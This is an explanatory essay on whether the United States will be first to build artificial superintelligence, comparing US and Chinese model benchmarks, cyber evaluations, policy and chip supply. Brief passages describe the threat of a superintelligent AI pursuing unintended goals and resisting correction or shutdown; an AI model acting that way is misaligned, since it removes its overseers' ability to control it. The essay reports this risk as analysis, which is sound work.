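# Whether the United States will be first to develop artificial superintelligence, and the strategic risk if a rival is

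## What superintelligence is, and what being first would mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from science and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Nobody has demonstrated such a system, and researchers disagree about when, or whether, anyone will. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea familiar to people who study AI. Governments care about superintelligence because a state that alone had it might gain an enormous advantage over every other state. At the end of 2026, American companies have the strongest AI models, and many people in Washington expect the United States to reach superintelligence before China, its main rival.

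### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set the bar for AGI slightly higher, at the level of the most competent humans. They note that many people now expect AGI within a decade while a few think it has already arrived, and part of that disagreement is surely about the definition. There is less room for such disagreement about superintelligence, since they suggest the gap between it and us could be like the gap between us and frogs.

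Today's AI systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. Computers set these weights through training. They repeatedly run the model on examples from an enormous collection, measure how far each output is from the wanted one, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The computing power used to train and run models is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

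Training a strong model takes a great deal of compute, almost none of which is needed to copy it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term is relative, so a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary next year. For the same reason, analysts express a country's lead in months, meaning how much sooner its best models reach a given capability than another country's do.

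An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Researchers build a system that is good at AI research, it helps them build a better one, and the better one helps them build the next one faster. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems could also speed up the loop by designing better chips and helping to make more of them. They think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the process, though they also point to serious sceptics, including the philosopher David Thorstad. A country that arrives second has time to catch up if progress stays gradual, but may not if there is an explosion.

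On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites and policy documents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the new name covers whatever US law already defines as AI, and Trump's science adviser has 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. The existing legal definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, including spam filters. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, observed that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". An American official who claims leadership in super intelligence may therefore be claiming only that the country is ahead in AI.

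### Five senses of "first"

The word "first" is about as slippery. A country could be:

- first to build the system, if a company or laboratory on its territory trains it before anyone elsewhere does;
- first to recognise it, if people with the authority to act find out what the system is;
- first to use it at scale, with many copies doing real work in laboratories, factories, ministries and armed forces;
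- first to turn it into power, meaning wealth, weapons or influence that other states have to reckon with;
- first to have it and keep control of it, so that the system goes on doing what its holders intend and nobody else commands a copy.

Building a superintelligence, knowing what it can do and putting it to use may not happen together. They nearly did in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government ran the work, knew what it had, and used it within weeks of the first test. With AI, private companies build the models and find out what they can do by testing them afterwards. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

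Putting a superintelligence to use can also be slow, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Rendall and colleagues take this point from sceptics of rapid change. How much power a superintelligence would bring is a separate question. The extreme possibility is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of superiority sufficient to achieve complete world domination.

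Control differs from the other items in the list because a country can lose it without any rival doing anything. An AI system may pursue goals other than those its developers intended, and a superintelligent one might be impossible to correct or switch off. In that case, the first country to build it would gain nothing from being first.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an American company finishes training a superintelligence, and a week later foreign spies copy the weights. The United States was first to build one, but the spies' country can now run the copy without training a model of its own, if it has enough chips. If the company spends three months on safety tests while the other country puts its copy to work at once, that country is first to use superintelligence and perhaps first to gain power from it. The company still controls its own copy, but it no longer has the only one. Some of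 the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. That may be too strong, since the company keeps its staff, methods and data centres and can train a successor, but a week's lead gives it very little advantage by itself.

Even without theft, the company's own government might not know that the system exists. American rules allow for this. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no mandatory licence, and officials may not interpret it as creating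 one.

The review period is counted back from a planned release, so a company that kept its best system for its own research would have no date to count from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns Congress that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. A cyber benchmark might also fail to distinguish a superintelligence, which would presumably do very well on it, from a model that was good at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

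The heise online article *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* raises the possibility that a company might itself underestimate what it has built and simply release the model.

America would be first in this case in the sense that the company is based there, but the company's executives could use the system and the president could not. The government has ways to intervene, but only if officials know the system exists. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has already required Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

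The remaining case is a near tie, in which two countries arrive within a month of each other and it may be impossible to say which was first. AI capabilities grow unevenly, so one set of tests could show the American system reaching superintelligence in March and the Chinese one in April, while another set could reverse the order. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal pace. At that rate, a month's lead is worth ten months of ordinary progress. That is a real advantage in research, but a much smaller one in building factories or re-equipping an army. A country that arrives second but has more chips or industry could still be first to use its system at scale. If progress were much faster, a month's lead might be decisive, and nobody can know the pace beforehand.

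### Beall's two races

The word "race" is similarly ambiguous. In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, testified to the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with China that the United States was in two races. One was for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge through AI. This was a familiar kind of great-power competition, and he thought America could win it by guarding its technology from theft, cutting bureaucracy and getting American AI into use at home and among allies.

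He described the other race, towards superintelligence, as humanity against time and its own creation. In his view, any nation that develops ASI under present conditions, especially a hostile one, could cause an existential crisis. He said this race "cannot be won – only survived". He recommended a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if the two sides could find a way to verify it.

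The distinction is useful because it is easy to mistake evidence about one race for evidence about the other. American companies could sell AI to most of the world and still reach superintelligence second. They could also reach it first and lose control of it. But the two races are less separate than Beall made them sound. The same companies compete in both, with the same chips and largely the same models, and commercial revenue pays for research that might lead to ASI. This makes it difficult to follow his advice to accelerate in one race while negotiating over the other. His claim that nobody can win the race to superintelligence also assumes that developers would be unable to control what they build. Someone who expects them to keep control will think the race can be won, and will want America to win it.

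### How being first became an American goal

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a domestic AI industry worth about $150 billion. Many Americans took this as a challenge. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that China would be ahead by 2025, which did not happen. The plan was about industry and national strength. Whether China is aiming at superintelligence is still disputed.

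Over the following years, the American goal in the competition shifted to building AGI before anyone else. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

Trump's goal, when he returned to office in January 2025, was broader and vaguer. His order that month, reprinted by CustomsMobile, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America’s global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. They published it in July as *Winning the Race*. That month Trump also issued an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), asking that the United States lead in developing frontier AI and that the rest of the world adopt American AI technology. So at that point the White House distinguished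 between building AI first and having the most widely used AI.

In July 2026 Trump said the United States was well ahead of China in AI and needed to expand its energy supply rapidly to stay there, according to *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (IANS, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump responded the next day that he wanted to keep the lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026).

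In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. STL.News's *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high." By 19 November Trump was telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence and that "we just invented SI", according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. The claim to lead is defensible if SI means AI in general. The claim to have just invented SI is wrong on either reading, because AI was invented decades ago and nobody has invented ASI.

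### The inference

Behind much of this lies an argument that people rarely spell out:

1. America has the strongest AI now.
2. So America will be first to reach superintelligence.
3. So Washington can set aside the danger that a rival gets there first.

Trump has come close to asserting the first two lines outright, saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Rendall and colleagues quote him and reply that there is no guarantee the winner would be the United States. The third line is more often assumed than stated, and Clayton's remark suggests that he, at least, does not hold it.

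The second line follows from the first only if the lead lasts until a date that nobody knows, against rivals who may copy or steal what they cannot build. Reaching the third line requires more than a forecast that America will probably be first. Even at 90 per cent, that forecast leaves a one-in-ten chance that America will not be first, and defence planners do not normally ignore a risk that large when the outcome is this serious. The third line also assumes that building superintelligence first brings recognition, use, power and control, and a single theft in the week after training could be enough to make that assumption false.

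## How far ahead American models are

The United States does have the strongest AI now, as that inference assumes. Most of the broad measurements that analysts published in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. But some estimates are as low as six weeks, and Chinese models lead on a few tests, so people can support different conclusions by choosing which results to cite.

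### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. To measure a lead in months, an analyst takes the best Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first scored as high. If the Chinese model was released in June and an American model first reached that score the previous December, the lead is six months.

Chinese and American scores rarely match exactly, because companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. Counting from the release of the weaker American model overstates the gap, and counting from the release of the stronger one understates it. Alternatively, one can fit a line through each country's best scores over time and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught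 Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method but acknowledges that it can hide a sudden change of trend.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also estimates the gap by fitting trend lines. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated.

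Before it can draw a line, CAISI has to reduce the results from many benchmarks to one number per model. It borrows a method called item response theory from the psychology of exams. Raw marks are a poor way to compare students who sat different papers, since one paper may have been harder. The theory gets round this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the pattern of who got what right. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

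p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of success is one half. Its odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels the difficulty, so under this formula a stronger model's odds are the same multiple of a weaker model's on every task.

CAISI rates models' abilities on a scale like the one used for chess, where a difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in odds (NIST, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

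The same 14-fold difference in odds produces a larger or smaller gap in success rates depending on how hard the tasks are. On tasks where DeepSeek succeeds 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 per cent of the time, a gap of 51 percentage points. If DeepSeek's rate is 90 per cent, GPT-5.5's should be about 99 per cent, a gap of only nine points, so easy tests make unequal models look nearly equal. The 14 is also approximate. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, and if the two errors are independent, the true multiple could be between about 11 and 18.

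How many months a gap in points represents also depends on how fast American models are improving. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The best American models had therefore improved by roughly 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At half that rate, the same gap would have been a lead of about 16 months.

### Where DeepSeek was behind

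The formula assumes that a model has one general ability, so that a model as good as another at mathematics should be as good at hacking. The scores on the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran show how rough this assumption is:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
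| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and doctoral-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

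DeepSeek was almost level in mathematics but far behind on the first three. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics competition but scored 40 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against GPT-5's 73.5 per cent.

With scores this uneven, the overall gap depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of its five domains the same weight, however many benchmarks the domain contains. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so those two tests count for 40 per cent of the total, while the three mathematics competitions share 20 per cent. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would probably have produced a smaller gap. It is hard to say which method is right, because there is no obvious way to weigh hacking against mathematics.

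### Rival estimates

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a method similar to CAISI's for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

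An average over several years is steadier than a single test, but it doesn't measure today's lead. The index scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 a score of 145.3, plausibly off by roughly three points either way. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year, so three points equal about two and a half months of progress. The difference between a six-month and an eight-month lead is within that error.

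The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, but only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the open models four to seven months behind. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

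UK AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

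This compares open models with closed ones. In practice that is roughly a comparison of China with America, because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones American, but it would leave out a strong Chinese model with unpublished weights. UK AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other skills.

The smallest of the well-known figures is a gap of 2.7 per cent on a public preference leaderboard, reported in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. On leaderboards of this type, people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The percentage means very little because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. Adding a thousand points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing anyone's vote. Top ratings on these sites are around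 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. If 400 points again mean tenfold odds, voters would choose the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. That preference is real but mild, and it mostly concerns requests that both models handle well.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the gap appeared to close. On July 16th Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights within two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Axios relied mainly on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). In Arena's general text ranking it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and its price was 40 per cent lower.

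Moonshot was more modest, conceding in its announcement that Kimi K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". Jack Clark, who quotes the announcement in *Import AI 465*, is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. He called the model's benchmark scores exceptionally strong but suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the benchmarks, making it somewhat worse at other tasks.

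A week later UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, published a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, which the best American models achieved for an average of 20 flaws and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the exploit test. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

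The institutes called these results preliminary, and ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so the difference between 17 and 28.5 would understate how far behind Kimi K3 was.

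Still, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models had managed six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. It was well behind the best American models but well ahead of GLM-5.2, which had averaged step 11.

scaling01 worked out what all this meant in months and got two answers. The first used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On that index Kimi K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's index, for which scaling01 calculated a preliminary score from the published results, the gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. On FrontierMath,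 a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

Axios was right that Kimi K3 was close to the best American models at some things many customers pay for, but wrong to say the lead had been erased. The hard tests are probably better evidence than the votes on web pages about who will reach superintelligence first. But scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on one hard test, KernelBench, which measures how well a model writes the low-level code that gets the most out of AI chips. AI researchers need this skill to run their experiments, so a country trying to speed up its own AI research would care about it more than most of the skills on which Kimi K3 lagged.

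### Why the figures disagree

The company that announces a model usually chooses the benchmarks, and its choice can change the measured gap by months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's the gap was eight months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

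Contamination is a related problem. When a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can get into the training data, and a model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also train on material that resembles the test without copying it. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, are not public, and DeepSeek did badly on both. This is consistent with contamination of the public benchmarks, but the two private tests may just be harder.

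American companies do this too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning to benchmarks as standard across the industry, and says many companies buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. SPAR (2026) compared 194 pairs of developer-reported and independent scores, and found that the developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. It also found that the gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

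Which model leads can depend on how a benchmark is run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3 without tools and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. When both models could search the web and run code, DeepSeek scored 63.9 and Claude 63.6. The first comparison may be more useful for judging what a model understands, and the second for judging what it can get done.

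CAISI has a stake in the result. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and when it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report was "clear that American AI dominates". The same announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, described CAISI as a key part of the agency's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre probably has a political agenda. That suspicion is fair, but any bias is probably small compared with the effect of choosing different benchmarks. CAISI explained its method, checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results, and arrived at a figure one month above Epoch AI's long-run average.

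None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April, and in June released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be almost as capable. For more than three months, a comparison of publicly released models would have understated the American lead. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even stronger models when Kimi K3 came out, and thinks more thorough American safety testing could add about another month to the lead.

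Chinese companies can hold models back too. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without benchmark scores, and OhmyNews reports that customers could get it only through a monthly subscription. A model that a Chinese company or ministry used only internally would not appear in the statistics. I know of no reason to expect the two countries' unreleased models to be ahead of their public ones by the same amount.

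### Evaluations since October 2026

The newest results differ as sharply as the older ones. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, reported that the US lead over China had shrunk to a record low of 3 per cent, from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the figure came from LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

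About three weeks later, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of the weight fell on tests with private questions or hidden answers. On the new index, a newer version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the change widened the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot had not yet published its weights.

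Contamination may account for some of the extra nine points, but Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to practical agent tasks, and points on the old scale need not equal points on the new one. The Chinese models did not do badly at everything. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's two coding tests. DeepSeek narrowly beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the other, in which maintainers of real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes.

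Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch AI's method to Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 and found it as good at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. But a Chinese model came out ahead in a test published on 23 November by the Israeli security company A Security. The company built new web applications with hidden flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models tested, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

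That is good evidence that the Chinese models' skill at hacking is more than memorised answers. It is weaker evidence of how far ahead the United States is, because the five American models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none from Anthropic. Each model also worked inside A Security's system of four agents, which may have helped the weaker ones plan.

By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if the United States tightens its restrictions.

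### Whether the gap is widening

The American lead, measured in months, seems to have shrunk between 2023 and 2025 and to have stayed at around half a year since. SPAR found that it had narrowed substantially since 2023. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between open and closed models narrowing over two years to between four and eight months. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

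Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap has narrowed further. On UK AISI's hacking tests, it was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been only four months behind on average since January. But Barry's later figure for hacking, six to seven months, is back near the top of UK AISI's newer range, and a single release can change the result a lot. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 widened it in November. Because the measurements are so noisy, "roughly steady" is the safest description of the gap.

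A steady lead in months can still be a growing lead in capability. If Chinese models always trail by six months, the gap is 10 points when American models gain 10 points in six months, and 20 points when they later gain 20 in the same time. This may partly explain why people read the same data differently. The Decoder took CAISI's chart to show a widening gap and contrasted it with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed fairly constant. CAISI itself said that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months.

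### What a benchmark lead leaves open

None of these scales has a point that marks superintelligence. They rank models by the tasks they can do, and people wrote nearly all of those tasks, with answers that people could check. GPT-5.5 got every question right on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, so a far better mathematician would get the same score. To place a superintelligence on the scale, evaluators would need tasks that the best human experts can't do and a reliable way to grade the answers. An American lead on today's tasks is some indirect evidence about who will lead on those harder ones.

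The usual lead in months is also backward-looking, because it gives the age of the American model that China has just matched. How long China will take to match today's best American model is more important. Kimi K3 matched an American model that was about five months old. But scaling01's central estimates were that Moonshot would catch up with Claude Mythos Preview 8.6 months after its release and Z.ai 8.8 months after, and a projection from China's overall trend gave 11 months. These forecasts assume that recent trends continue, which an intelligence explosion or a new training method would upset.

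A benchmark tests one model under a fixed budget, but a race to superintelligence would be between research organisations. If two countries had equally good models, the one that could run ten times as many copies would have an advantage. The American lead has also at times belonged to only two companies. When scaling01 compared developers in July, Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of the Chinese companies on the Artificial Analysis index, but Google was behind them.

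## What the American lead rests on

The United States has far more AI chips than China, so it could run far more copies of a strong model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) argued that these chips matter more than benchmark scores at a single point in time. Frontier AI also requires electricity, money and skilled people, and China is well ahead on electricity.

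### Computing power

Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate comes from customs records and includes the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

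JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) shows a much smaller American lead in data centres of all kinds, with 53.7 gigawatts of capacity against China's 31.9. But many data centres hold ordinary servers, which are little use for training frontier models. China can build and power data centres but lacks the chips to put in them.

One of China's AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Analysts use the H100, a chip that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, began shipping in 2022, as a unit of computing power. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

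The lead in compute can also be measured in years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If its stock grew at that rate, a country with a seventh of America's computing power would need a little over two years to reach America's present level (2.5^2.15 ≈ 7.2). Yet the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones.

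Part of the explanation, as Epoch AI points out, is that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which the 10 per cent figure doesn't include, and they learn from American work. Much of the American advantage is therefore in reserve. Companies could turn more compute to research if they thought superintelligence was close, though they would have to take it away from paying customers.

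### Nvidia and Huawei

China's leading designer of AI chips is Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company. Epoch AI compared its expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's:

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Peak speed of the chip compared (4-bit operations per second) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | 8 terabytes a second | 4 terabytes a second |
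| Total output in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips and each is much slower, so it produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, which often limits how fast a finished model produces answers. If the Ascend costs about $20,000 and the B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

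Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But data moving between distant chips shares connections with other traffic, and the chips sit idle while they wait for the data. Good software can keep most traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

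Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed with each of the next two generations, but Nvidia's are improving too. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

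### Why the machines matter most

The immediate limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stored more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

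China is building factories that can ease the memory shortage, but the machines that print the smallest circuits will be much harder to replace. Chipmakers print a circuit by shining light through a pattern onto silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China.

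SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, works around this by using older machines to print one layer in several passes. The extra passes raise costs and make errors more likely. Even then, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Making the chips bigger is one way to compensate, but it wastes silicon. If defects fall at random with density D, the chance that a chip of area A has none is

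Y = e^(−DA).

If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only about 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work at the same defect density. This is probably why Huawei shrank the pieces of silicon in its latest Ascend from about 665 square millimetres to about 400.

Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030, and JPMorganChase's analysts think a Chinese manufacturer is at least ten years from threatening ASML. Huawei hopes to manage without EUV machines by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made this way isn't due until 2030.

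The ban on EUV machines has not stopped China from buying other chipmaking equipment. The three biggest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion there in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. China's direct imports of tools from the United States fell by more than a third that year, while its imports from Malaysia more than doubled. An analyst quoted by KrASIA attributed the shift mainly to American companies opening factories in Southeast Asia.

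### How export controls work

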